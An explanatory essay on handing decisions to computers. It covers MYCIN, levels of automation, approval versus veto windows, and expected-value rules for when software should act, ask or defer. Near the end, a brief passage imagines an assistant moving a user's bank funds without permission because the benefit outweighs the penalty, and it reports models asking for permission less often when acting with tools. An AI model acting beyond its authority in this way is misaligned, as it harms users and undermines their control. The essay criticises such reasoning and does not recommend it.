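# Delegating difficult decisions to computers: from presenting options to making the choice

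## What it means for a computer to decide

Delegating a decision to a computer means letting it make a choice that a person could have made. Businesses have delegated small decisions this way for more than half a century. For example, a computer may reorder parts when stock runs low, which a manager used to do. People tend to delegate larger decisions gradually. A *decision support system*, software that helps a person decide, may only gather information, or it may list options, score them and recommend one, while the person still chooses. More autonomous systems act unless someone stops them in time, and the most autonomous act alone. Hospitals, armed forces and public agencies all use software that falls somewhere in this range.

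People who argue about such systems often mean different things by "decide". In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff. The computer had only worked out which employees had the least seniority, after somebody in management chose to cut a fifth of the staff and somebody chose seniority as the test.

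### Finding the problem, designing options, choosing

A standard account, described in 1960 by Herbert Simon, the American economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, divides a decision into three phases. In the *intelligence* phase (Simon borrowed the military sense of the word) someone searches the surroundings for conditions that call for a decision. In the *design* phase they invent, develop and analyse possible courses of action. In the *choice* phase they pick one, and only this phase is *selection*. In Simon's view, working out an option may send a manager back to the intelligence phase for more facts, and each phase contains smaller decisions with phases of their own.

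Gorry and Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, argued that whether a computer can take over a phase of a decision depends on whether anyone can write down a procedure for it. They called a phase with such a procedure "structured". In the simplest kind of stock control, all three phases are structured. The system detects a problem when stock falls below a set reorder point, uses a formula to work out how much to buy, and adopts the answer without asking anyone. By contrast, nobody has a reliable procedure for any phase of buying another company. Gorry and Morton thought that when no phase is structured, a computer can only supply data and useful ways of displaying it.

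Between these extremes, people and computers share the work. In one arrangement Gorry and Morton described, a person and a computer look for the problem together, and the computer then designs the options and chooses one. So even in 1971, the final choice was not by definition reserved for people. But no rule could make most of the decisions that senior managers cared about, such as those on mergers, new products and budgets. For those, the early systems provided models and information and left the choice to the manager. Gorry and Morton called them management decision systems, but they became known as decision support systems.

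This division of labour depended on what people knew how to write down, and it was never meant to be permanent. Stock reordering had once been the work of a well-paid middle manager, whose skill made a real difference to profits. By 1971 a formula did the job better than most people, on average and for standard items. Gorry and Morton expected computers to steadily take over more decisions in the same way. They also noticed that building a support system speeds this up, because the builder has to work out how the manager decides, and a decision process is easier to program once someone has set it out in full. This did not worry them, because they thought managers would find ten new problems for every one the machine took over.

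### Ability and power

One can still doubt that the stock computer decides anything. Perhaps the person who installed the formula made all the decisions, and the computer carries them out.

Moor approached this doubt by distinguishing two senses of "decide". In the narrow sense, to decide is just to select, as when someone picks a card for a magician. In the broad sense, deciding also includes investigating the possible courses of action and weighing them against each other before selecting one. The narrow sense corresponds roughly to Simon's choice phase, and the broad sense to his whole sequence. A sceptic can then grant that computers decide in the narrow sense, much as a tossed coin does, but deny that they ever decide in the broad sense.

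Moor's counterexample was a program for playing checkers (draughts) that the computer scientist Arthur Samuel had written. It could not play by examining every line to the end of the game. Samuel estimated that this would involve some 10⁴⁰ choices of moves and, even at three choices per thousandth of a microsecond, 10²¹ centuries. So the program looked a few moves ahead and gave each resulting position a score, built up from features of the board:

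score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each *f* measures some configuration of pieces and squares, and each *w* is a weight that sets how much that feature counts. The program adjusted the weights as it played, sometimes against itself, and tried out new features from a stockpile. It began as a poor player and went on to beat a champion. Moor was cautious about the win, since proof of competence would need a long record against varied opponents. His point was that the program was deciding in the broad sense, however well it played, because it identified the available moves, evaluated them and selected one. Its use of a polynomial is no objection, because a person could choose moves with the same polynomial, only more slowly.

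Moor argued that deciding does not have to be conscious. He pointed to drivers in heavy traffic, who make one complicated decision after another while thinking about something else.

An objection that is harder to dismiss is that only the people who use computers decide, just as a carpenter, not the hammer, builds a house. Moor answered that this confuses the *ability* to make decisions with the *power* to make them. Ability is competence at the task, while power depends on being in the right position and having the authority. Many Americans may be able to make presidential decisions, but only one at a time has the power to, through an election under the Constitution. Voters use the president to make decisions, in a perfectly good sense of "use", but the president still makes them. In the same way, people can use a computer to make decisions and the computer can still make them.

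This seems right, and it refutes the claim that users are the *only* ones who decide, but it doesn't settle how much of the responsibility stays with them. As Moor saw, the analogy also fails in one respect, because a president has to answer for a decision and nobody can sue a computer. Moor insisted on the word "decide" for a practical reason. Handing over the power to decide means handing over control, and people who call the machine a mere tool are likely to miss how much control they have given up.

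An organisation can put a bad program in charge or keep a good one as an adviser, so a program's power to decide need not match its ability. Kari Gwen Coleman's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarises Moor's view that computers able to make decisions should not necessarily have the power to make them. The one power Moor would always withhold is that of setting our basic goals and values. Engineers call a system *open-loop* if it recommends a course of action that the user may decline, and *closed-loop* if it makes the decision and acts on it without human oversight.

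### MYCIN, a program that could choose and only advised

The clearest early case of ability without power is MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan, Stanley Cohen and others built at Stanford University in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* breaks the doctor's task into four steps, all of which MYCIN carried out. The doctor judges whether the patient has an infection that needs treatment, works out which organism is likely to be causing it, lists the drugs that might work, and picks the best drug or combination for this patient. These steps are close to Simon's phases, with the first two as intelligence, the third as design and the fourth as choice.

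The program worked from a few hundred rules of the form "if these things are true, conclude that". One rule applied to patients more than ten days old who had caught bacterial meningitis in hospital, had no organisms visible on the stained sample and had no history of neurosurgery. For these patients, the rule gave evidence of strength 0.75 that the bacterium *E. coli* was a cause, and weaker evidence for several others. The program reasoned backward from its goal. To choose a drug, it needed the likely organisms, so it looked for rules that draw conclusions about organisms and then asked the doctor for the information those rules required.

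The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a session about a 34-year-old man with meningitis. After 43 numbered questions the program printed its "preferred therapy recommendation", ampicillin together with gentamicin, with doses worked out from the patient's weight. Then it offered the next choice. The user struck out ampicillin, and the program came back with gentamicin and penicillin and rated the two plans as equivalent. At any point the user could type WHY to learn the reason for a question, or HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion. So the program had made a selection, in the full sense, and the doctor remained free to ignore it. (In this case the doctors had not used MYCIN to treat the man at all.)

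MYCIN's ability to decide is harder to measure than that of a checkers program, whose moves either lead to a win or don't. Moor described decisions like those in checkers as made under clear standards, where a track record is enough. If someone keeps picking winning horses, it hardly matters whether they can explain how. Under fuzzy standards, where it is hard to class a decision as correct or incorrect, the reasons given for it matter more, and providing them is one use of the WHY and HOW commands. The standards for choosing antibiotics are fairly fuzzy. In two early trials, experts approved about 75% of MYCIN's advice. Its developers recall in *The Problem of Evaluation* that this seemed low for a true expert, but they did not know how often experts would approve of one another's advice.

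*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program on ten difficult meningitis cases. Each case had ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had received, and those of five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight outside experts judged all hundred without knowing who had written which, or that one prescriber was a program. They rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five specialists and 30% for the student. Ten cases is a very small sample, and the best specialist trailed MYCIN by only two ratings out of eighty, so the trial is good evidence that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists but poor evidence that it was better. The trial also shows that experts often disagree with one another.

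MYCIN performed well enough to pass its trial, but it was never given any power to decide, and doctors never routinely used it as an adviser either. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives reasons that have little to do with the quality of MYCIN's choices. Doctors were mostly content with how they already picked antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy, a session could take half an hour to an hour.

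### Three ways for a decision to be difficult

The same antibiotic decision shows why people are tempted to hand choices over, because it can be hard in three separate ways.

One difficulty is lack of time. A laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify an organism for certain, and a patient with meningitis may be too ill to wait, so the doctor has to prescribe on early evidence. Better calculation helps here. A program can work out from the first test results and the patient's history which organisms a drug must cover, and even a slow MYCIN session took far less than two days. The meningitis trial tested prescribing before anyone had identified the cause, and in all ten cases MYCIN's drugs would have worked against the organism later found.

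Another difficulty is having too much information, or information that gives only probabilities. At Stanford's hospital, laboratory tests found 82% of *E. coli* samples sensitive to gentamicin, but doctors seldom used such figures except as a general impression from recent patients. One of the ten trial cases was a patient with tuberculous meningitis. A subtle clue was that the patient had had headache and other neurological symptoms for a week before admission. Five of the nine human prescribers chose either no drugs or drugs that would not have treated the disease. Yu and colleagues credit MYCIN's success partly to its being systematic, because once a rare disease is in the rules, the program checks for it every time. Gorry and Morton had made a similar point about managers, who they thought had plenty of data but lacked good methods for processing it. Here too, better calculation is the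 right kind of help, although it can't remove the uncertainty, since a drug that works on 82% of samples still fails on the rest.

The remaining difficulty is conflict between values. Hospitals restrict some antibiotics because heavy use breeds resistant bacteria, which harm later patients. Suppose (the numbers are only illustrative) that a restricted drug would raise a patient's chance of recovery from 90% to 93%, but that each course makes the drug slightly less useful to everyone who needs it afterwards. More data and a better model would improve both estimates, but they would not determine how much weight to give later patients relative to the current one. For someone who thinks that every life counts equally and that doctors should maximise the total benefit, a computer may well be able to calculate the answer. But someone who thinks a doctor owes special loyalty to the current patient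 will reject that calculation, however accurate the estimates are.

Calculation can sometimes resolve such a conflict by finding an option that serves both sides. In eight of the ten trial cases, the doctors who treated the patients gave two or three drugs. Yu and colleagues judged that a single drug, or none, would have been enough in six of those eight. If a narrower drug protects the patient just as well, nobody has to weigh that patient against later ones. But when it protects the patient slightly less well, a program can recommend a drug only because someone has already decided how much weight to give each side.

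## The steps from listing options to acting alone

MYCIN recommended drugs and left the prescribing to doctors. Many arrangements lie between that and a machine that treats patients by itself, and engineers usually describe them with a ten-level scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed the scale in a study of how to control undersea vehicles from a distance. An operator at the surface might let a computer-controlled arm unscrew a nut on its own and then take back control. This work is partly automated, but Thomas Sheridan later recalled that people at the time thought of a system as either automated or not.

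The original table ran to three pages, and later writers usually condense it. The best-known short version is in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table below applies that version to an imaginary hospital system that proposes doses of gentamicin, one of the antibiotics MYCIN recommended. Too little gentamicin leaves the infection alive, and too much can damage the kidneys and the hearing. A computer-controlled pump can deliver the drug. (The doses and times are made up.)

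| Level | What the software does | What the doctor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Everything: work out the dose, order it and have a nurse give it |
| 2 | Lists all twelve dosing schedules that the hospital uses | Choose any of the twelve, or write a different order |
| 3 | Shows three of the twelve | Choose one of the three, or think of another without help |
| 4 | Recommends 320 mg once a day | Order that dose or a different one |
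| 5 | Recommends the dose, and starts the pump if the doctor approves | Start the dose by saying yes, or prevent it by saying no or doing nothing |
| 6 | Announces the dose, and starts the pump after ten minutes unless the doctor objects | Stop the dose within the ten minutes |
| 7 | Gives the dose, then always tells the doctor | Treat any ill effects and try to change later doses |
| 8 | Gives the dose, and tells the doctor only if asked | Ask what it gave, and then respond |
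| 9 | Gives the dose, and tells the doctor only if the program decides to | Respond to whatever it reports |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the doctor | Nothing, short of disconnecting the pump |

Up to level 4, nothing happens until the doctor places an order. At levels 5 and 6, the doctor's answer, or lack of one, determines whether the pump starts. From level 7 on, the software makes every choice, and levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the doctor finds out. Finding out can still matter a good deal, because gentamicin does much of its damage by building up over several days, and a doctor who hears about Monday's dose may be able to change Tuesday's. Hearing about an action afterwards is much less useful when nobody can undo it, as with firing a missile.

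### Four functions inside one system

Most real systems do some jobs by themselves and leave others to people, so a single level doesn't describe them well. Parasuraman and his co-authors therefore divided the work into four functions that designers can automate to different degrees. In the hospital, *acquiring information* means fetching the patient's weight and kidney tests. *Analysing information* means estimating how fast the kidneys will clear the drug, and so how much will be in the blood tomorrow. *Selecting* means choosing a dose, and *acting* means setting the pump. Roughly, acquiring and analysing information belong to Simon's intelligence phase, selecting covers his design and choice phases, and acting comes after all three.

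Suppose that in one hospital, software collects the test results and predicts the blood levels, a doctor chooses the dose, and a nurse sets the pump. In another, a nurse types in the test results, and the software predicts the blood levels, chooses the dose and sets the pump. Calling both systems half automated would hide the fact that only the first leaves the choice of dose to a doctor.

The functions affect one another, though. If the software overestimates how well a patient's kidneys work, every dose on the doctor's list will look safer than it is. The doctor still chooses the dose, but bases the choice on an error they may be unable to detect.

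Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging each degree of automation mainly by how it affects the performance of the people involved, and then by how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes are. They also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can add the work of coordinating with the machine.

### Objections to the levels

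Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, put human control and automation on separate axes in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), whereas the scale seems to imply that more of one means less of the other. He had once drawn the same line from human control to automation in a textbook, but came to think it was a mistake. An airbag has a lot of automation and almost no human control, because there is no time for any. Playing the piano is the reverse, and a mousetrap has little of either. A surgical robot can have a lot of both, since it helps the surgeon make more precise cuts.

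In Shneiderman's view, a designer can give too much control to either the computer or the person. Boeing gave its 737 MAX aircraft software that could act on the flight controls, but left it out of the pilots' manual and did not train pilots to override it. But few people would want pilots to have complete control over reverse thrust. On jet aircraft, a safety lock prevents them from using it until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

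This is convincing about systems as a whole. If dosing software lets a doctor try out any dose and see the predicted level in the blood, it adds automation and control together. But what it automates is the analysis. On the narrower question of who selects tonight's dose, there is still a trade-off, because either the pump waits for the doctor or it doesn't. So the objection counts mostly against giving a whole system one level, and dividing the work into four functions already avoids that. (Shneiderman disagrees, and thinks that the four functions refine the scale but keep its underlying message that full automation is the goal.)

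Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, wanted designers to start instead from interdependence, meaning the ways in which people and machines rely on each other to get the work done. A level doesn't describe this reliance. Suppose the software has a week of kidney results, while the nurse knows that the weight in the record is a guess because the patient was too ill to stand on the scales. Choosing a good dose requires both. The doctor may approve a dose based on the wrong weight at level 5, or choose from a list of doses based on it at level 2, so changing the level doesn't fix the problem. It would help if the software displayed the weight it had used and asked the nurse to confirm it.

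The levels have also disappointed people who hoped to plan or predict with them. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, called them attractive but unproductive as a scientific basis for planning new systems. A Board report on autonomy prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues to write *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, which attacks what they saw as widespread misconceptions about such systems. Jamieson and Skraaning report that in realistic simulations of complex process control, a system's level predicted little about how its operators behaved and performed. They were contributing to a journal debate that David Kaber of North Carolina State University had opened. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises the debate, including the criticism that a level does not identify who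 is responsible for the outcome.

Sheridan replied in the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale in the 1978 report was never meant as guidance for design. It was meant to counter the idea that a system is either automated or not, and Sheridan had already expressed surprise at how seriously people took it. This defence is fair for the 1978 report but not for the 2000 paper, in which Sheridan and two co-authors offered their model as an "objective basis" for deciding which functions to automate and how far. By then designers were using such scales anyway. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, includes a table of automation levels.

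The scale is still a convenient way to describe who makes a particular choice. It is less useful for showing how much control a person loses from one level to the next, because the steps vary in size.

### From a full list to one recommendation

When the system moves from level 2 to level 3, the doctor sees three schedules instead of twelve, so the program has already done most of the selecting. The doctor may not know which nine it rejected, or why. Perhaps it drops the lowest doses because they cure slightly fewer infections. A doctor whose patient is already losing their hearing might have preferred a low dose and would have noticed it in the full list, but now has to think of it unprompted. The person who writes the shortlisting rule can even determine the choice without recommending anything, by listing one sensible dose with two that no doctor would order.

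Somebody also chose the twelve dosing schedules on the full list, and a busy doctor may not read them all. A better design might show the rejected schedules in grey, give the reason for each rejection and let the doctor choose one anyway.

A doctor choosing among three doses has to compare them, weighing the danger to the kidneys against the danger that the infection survives. To accept a single recommended dose, the doctor only needs to find nothing wrong with it. Several doses might pass that test, so the dose the patient gets then depends on how the program weighs the two dangers. At level 4 the doctor can still order any dose, but may be prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it does not flag, instead of checking other evidence. MYCIN, which worked at level 4, made disagreeing a little easier by offering alternatives.

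### A drone with fewer and fewer options

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how responsible people feel as a machine takes away their options. They recruited participants online and analysed results from 274 of them. Each participant supervised a simulated delivery drone in ten 40-second videos. After thirty seconds, a sound and highlighted readings signalled trouble, such as a low battery, strong wind or an obstacle. Ten seconds later, the video disappeared and six actions appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. The participant had seven seconds to pick one.

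One group could choose any of the six actions. For the other groups, a simulated AI had greyed out all but four, two or one, so participants could see the rejected actions but not choose them. In each of the first nine videos, exactly one action saved the drone, and the AI always left it available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant had at least one to judge. Faas's team then asked participants to rate on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

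People who had only one action available felt less responsible than people who had two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. The one-action group also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt they had understood and foreseen it less. The groups did not differ significantly in how responsible they held the system's developer. The paper is inconsistent about how responsible they held the AI itself. The abstract reports no change, but the results include a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

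The one-action group was also the only one to save significantly more drones, because the only button that worked was always the right one. Two options were not clearly better than six, which is more surprising, since a blind guess succeeds half the time with two and only a sixth of the time with six. This is probably because the AI mostly removed actions that few people would have picked anyway. For the two-action and four-action groups, the experimenters kept the wrong actions that people had chosen most often in an earlier study.

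*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), the companion paper on the same experiment, hints that the number of options did matter at first. In one analysis, people with six options started out about 15 percentage points less accurate than people with two, but the gap had almost vanished by the ninth video. People with one option felt less autonomous than the others and generally found the task less meaningful, and these differences grew over about ten minutes of work. Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also made better decisions. But everyone learned after each video whether the drone had survived, so doing well may have made people feel autonomous instead of the other way round.

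Faas and colleagues concluded that designers can remove ineffective options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as some meaningful choice remains. The evidence is suggestive but thin. The participants were probably novices at flying drones, and no real drone could crash. The main result depends on answers to one question about one event. A professional flying a real aircraft, who would have to explain the outcome to an employer, might feel quite differently.

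The tenth video makes the result harder to interpret. No one in any group could have saved that drone, yet people who had two or more buttons felt more responsible for losing it than people who had one. Their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on having a choice, whether or not it could have changed anything. This makes the paper's warning that designers may be tempted to supply *pseudo-choices*, options that make no practical difference, more pressing. The groups also had different experiences before this video. People in the one-action group had seen the AI get nine answers right, so the crash was its first mistake. Many of the others had already crashed drones through their own choices and may have been more ready to blame themselves again.

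Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting everything could not save the drone. This makes the one-action condition an unusual version of level 5. In the hospital, a doctor who turns down 320 mg can order something else, so being asked for approval is much more useful to the doctor than to a participant whose only alternative is a crash.

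Faas and colleagues ask whether anyone should require human oversight if it improves performance only when the person has no choices left to make. Their experiment can't answer this, because a major reason for having an overseer is to catch the machine's mistakes, and none of the ten videos showed the AI making a mistake that a person could have corrected.

### From approval to veto

*Approval* is an arrangement in which the machine acts only after a person says yes. A *veto window* is a limited time in which a person can stop an action that otherwise goes ahead. The move from level 5 to level 6 replaces approval with a veto window. The doctor may see the same dose on the same screen, and can prevent it in either case. But under a veto window, doing nothing counts as accepting the dose rather than refusing it, even if the doctor was asleep, with another patient or still thinking.

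Suppose the software proposes 1,000 doses, of which 20 are wrong. The doctor reads 900 of the messages, each within ten minutes of its arrival, and catches every mistake in them. If errors are equally common in the other 100, 2 of those doses are wrong and 98 are right. With approval, no patient gets a wrong dose, but 98 patients wait for a dose they need. With a veto window, those 98 don't have to wait for the doctor, but two patients get a wrong dose. Here the veto window is better unless a wrong dose is more than 49 times as bad as a delay. A delay could be very bad for someone with meningitis, but an extra hour may hardly matter for someone with a mild infection, so approval is safer in the milder case.

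This calculation probably overstates how well the veto window works, because it assumes that the messages the doctor misses are no more likely than the rest to contain mistakes. On a crowded night, staff may both miss more messages and enter more wrong weights.

The length of the window also matters a great deal. In the 1978 version of level 6, the computer informs the person in plenty of time to stop the action. The 2000 version requires only a restricted time, and the Patriot air-defence missile system can leave its crew just a few seconds. If checking a dose takes five minutes and the window lasts one, the doctor can stop the pump on a hunch but can't review the dose. In practice, the system is then close to level 7, except that the doctor is notified slightly before the action instead of after it.

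Approval and veto also leave different records. An approval shows that somebody pressed the button, though not that they read the screen. When a veto window runs out without an objection, the hospital can't tell whether the doctor agreed with the dose or never saw it. It could log whether anyone opened the message, or have the software call a second doctor when the first doesn't answer. It could also combine approval and veto, for example letting the pump repeat yesterday's dose unless someone objects but requiring approval for any increase.

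## How a system picks an option and when it acts without asking

Software that recommends a dose needs a way to rank the doses. The standard method is to maximise *expected value*. For each dose, the program estimates the chance of each outcome, multiplies that chance by a number for how good or bad the outcome would be, and adds up the results. It then picks the dose with the highest total.

Suppose the hospital's software compares two daily doses of gentamicin for one patient. (The figures are invented.) It predicts that 320 mg has a 90% chance of curing the infection and a 10% chance of damaging the kidneys. For 240 mg, the chances are 86% and 4%. A cure counts for 100 points, and the table compares the doses under two different values for kidney damage.

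| Value of kidney damage | Total for 320 mg | Total for 240 mg | Dose picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 90 − 5 = 85 | 86 − 2 = 84 | 320 mg |
| −100 | 90 − 10 = 80 | 86 − 4 = 82 | 240 mg |

Both rows use the same predictions but lead to different choices. The choice switches when kidney damage counts about two-thirds as much as a cure. As with restricted antibiotics, more data can't determine how much each outcome should count, so a doctor could accept every prediction the software makes and still reject its recommendation.

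A program that picks an option relies on value judgments even if its designers don't write any into it. For example, software that always picks the dose with the highest cure rate gives no weight to kidney damage, and software trained to copy past prescriptions reproduces the value judgments of the doctors who wrote them.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Once the program has picked a dose, the same method can settle whether it should give the dose or ask a doctor first. Let *p* be the chance that the machine is right and *h* the chance that the person is right. A right action gains *B*, a wrong one loses *L*, and asking costs *c*, which includes the person's time and any harm from the delay. The options are then worth:

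- acting: pB − (1 − p)L
- asking: hB − (1 − h)L − c
- doing nothing: 0, or a stated loss if waiting does harm

This assumes that the person, once asked, makes the choice, and that their mistakes cost as much as the machine's. Acting can be rewritten as p(B + L) − L, and asking as h(B + L) − L − c. The −L is the same in both, so acting beats asking when

p > h − c/(B + L)

The machine should act alone if it is more accurate than the person, or if it is only slightly less accurate and asking isn't worth the trouble.

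If B = 10, L = 90, h = 0.95 and asking reduces the outcome's value by 2, then asking is worth 95 − 90 − 2 = 3 on average, and the machine should act alone when p is above 0.93. At p = 0.92, acting would be worth only 2, so the machine should ask. Doing nothing is never the best option here because it is worth 0.

Now suppose that asking carries a penalty of 20, because someone has to wake a specialist while the patient waits, and that doing nothing loses 50, because the infection goes untreated. Asking is now worth −15, and the threshold for acting falls to 0.75. If the hospital can't reach anyone, the machine should act whenever p is above 0.4, because acting is then better than doing nothing. At p = 0.45 the machine is more likely to be wrong than right, but acting loses 45 on average, while doing nothing loses 50.

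Higher stakes alone favour asking only if the person is more accurate than the machine. If B and L are both ten times as large and asking still subtracts 2 from the expected value, the threshold rises only from 0.93 to 0.948, and it stays below 0.95, the person's accuracy, however high the stakes. A machine that is right 94% of the time should therefore act alone at the original stakes and ask at the higher ones. A machine that is right 97% of the time should act alone in both cases, and asking would lower the expected value more at the higher stakes.

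If the person and the machine tend to make different mistakes, a person who checks the machine's answer may be right more often than either alone, and *h* should then be the accuracy of the two together. Sometimes only the possible loss grows. If L rises to 990 while B stays at 10, acting is better than doing nothing only when p is above 0.99, so when waiting is harmless, neither a machine that is right 97% of the time nor a doctor who is right 95% of the time should act.

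### Earlier versions of the calculation

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program that used this kind of reasoning. LookOut used the text of each message to estimate the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Its developers had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

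Suppose that opening a calendar the user wants is worth 1, as is doing nothing when the user doesn't want one. Opening an unwanted calendar is worth 0, leaving the user to open a wanted one is worth 0.5, and asking is worth 0.8 whether or not the user wants one. LookOut should then do nothing when the probability that the user wants a calendar is below 0.4, ask when it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and act when it is higher. An unwanted calendar is more annoying if the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should need a higher probability before it acts in that case. Users could also set the values or the thresholds themselves. When LookOut couldn't work out which day a message meant, it showed the whole week, which made a wrong guess less harmful.

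LookOut had to infer what its user wanted, but the user could simply say, so *h* was close to 1. A doctor choosing a dose can be wrong, so the calculation also has to include the doctor's errors.

A single accuracy figure can also mislead, because some errors are much worse than others. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) compares people and automation on both misses and false alarms, and accounts for how common failures are. Suppose one check in 1,000 is of a faulty pump. An automatic monitor misses 1% of faults and gives false alarms on 5% of healthy pumps, while a nurse misses 20% of faults and gives false alarms on 1% of healthy pumps. In 100,000 checks, the nurse makes about 1,000 mistakes and the monitor about 5,000, but the nurse misses 20 faults and the monitor misses one. The monitor is the better choice if a missed fault is more than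 about 210 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Do current AI systems ask at the right times?

In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) applied the calculation to a simulated robot arm that had failed at a task, for example by dropping an object, and had to diagnose the cause and make the matching repair. The right repair counted as 1 penalty point, a wrong one added 10, and a question added 3. A scripted stand-in for a human named the true cause 80% of the time, gave a vague answer 15% of the time and named a wrong cause 5% of the time. After a vague answer, the robot had to rely on its own diagnosis. If p is the probability that this diagnosis is right, the average penalty is 11 − 10p for acting and 6 − 1.5p for asking, so the robot should ask when p is below about 0.59. The threshold rises to 0.82 if a question adds 1 point and falls to 0.24 if it adds 6. If a question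 adds 10, the robot should never ask.

Pathak and Krishna told six fairly small open models the penalty for asking a question, and none properly adjusted how often it asked. One asked every time, whatever the penalty, while another asked in only 19% to 29% of cases even when the penalty was low. The models' stated confidence was no help either. When the robot had lost its grip on an object, one model always gave its confidence as 50 out of 100, and another always gave 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. Larger models might do better. For the four models with enough data, asking did raise accuracy to between 70% and 81%, whereas without asking none of them had beaten always guessing the most common cause.

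The robot also had an easier way to find out why a grasp had failed than asking a person. A classifier using the arm's force sensors could identify the cause 99% of the time, compared with 55% for the best classifier using the camera. Four of the six models diagnosed these failures better than the simple guess once they had the force readings as text. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers how long an AI agent should keep searching for an answer before it interrupts someone. In one worked case, the agent should ask immediately if the penalty for asking is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after six if it is 60.

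Language models that act as assistants mostly don't do this arithmetic explicitly. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten recent models on 156 short scenarios in which they could act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Some scenarios came in pairs that differed in one respect, such as whether the assistant would move a file to the trash or delete it permanently. The models chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was irreversible. This is the right direction, since an irreversible mistake has a larger L.

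But all ten models asked less often when they had to carry out tasks with simulated tools than when they judged an action somebody else proposed. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 4.2% of cases, down from 47.5%. The two tests differed in several ways, so it's unclear what caused the drop. Three of the models also took a test in which a written policy determined when to ask, and they followed it almost perfectly. The cases were easy, but the results suggest that a company might do better to work out the threshold itself and give the model a rule.

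If a system treats acting without permission as just another penalty in the expected-value calculation, a large enough benefit will outweigh it. An assistant could then justify moving all the money in someone's bank account into a very good investment without asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) rejects treating authorisation only as a penalty of this kind. It seems better to remove the unauthorised options first and then calculate expected value for the rest.

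Long tasks also raise the question of when the system should ask the user. If each of ten steps is 98% likely to be right, all ten will be right only about 82% of the time, and a mistake in the second step may spoil the next eight. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models the trade-off between interrupting the user often and catching mistakes late, and tests it with 48 people supervising an AI agent. Checking at intermediate steps cut the time to finish by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it.

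### Learning when to hand over a case

The rule requires the person's accuracy on the particular case, which may differ from their average. A doctor who is right 95% of the time overall may be right 99% of the time about common infections and 70% about rare ones. *Learning to defer* is a way to estimate such differences. Engineers train a model on past cases that include both the correct answer and the expert's answer, so that it learns when to answer and when to pass the case to the expert.

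*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) explains that the ideal system defers a case when the expert is at least as likely as the model to get it right. This is the rule above with no penalty for asking. In a common version, the model has one output for each possible answer and an extra one for "defer". Training strengthens the output for the correct answer in every case, and strengthens "defer" only in cases that the expert got right. On a new case, the system follows the strongest output.

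Most such systems treat the expert's accuracy as fixed, but people get tired. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy patients in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. With the figures used earlier (B = 10, L = 90, c = 2), a fall in *h* from 0.95 to 0.85 lowers the value of asking to −7. If waiting is harmless, the machine should then act when p is above 0.9 and otherwise do nothing, because asking the tired person is worse than doing nothing.

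Mou and colleagues' own system learns how an expert's accuracy usually changes over a session and also uses the expert's recent results. On chest X-rays, it raised the score from 0.79 to 0.84 on a standard measure of how well a system separates patients with a condition from those without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the radiologist was simulated, and they had exaggerated the effect of tiredness to make the methods easier to compare. They also tested the system on the recorded answers of three people who had labelled small photographs. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain could easily be due to chance.

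A system like this learns how well the expert is performing only from the cases it hands over. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it may not detect that the radiologist has rested and recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check.

Even good routing between a person and a model can't help much if the person is rarely right when the model is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 online participants on questions about science, long documents, deception and other subjects. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best method of choosing between them by confidence reached 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the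 model's confidence was a poor guide to which ones. The participants were not specialists, and experts would probably have corrected more of the model's mistakes.

### Giving the person a shortlist

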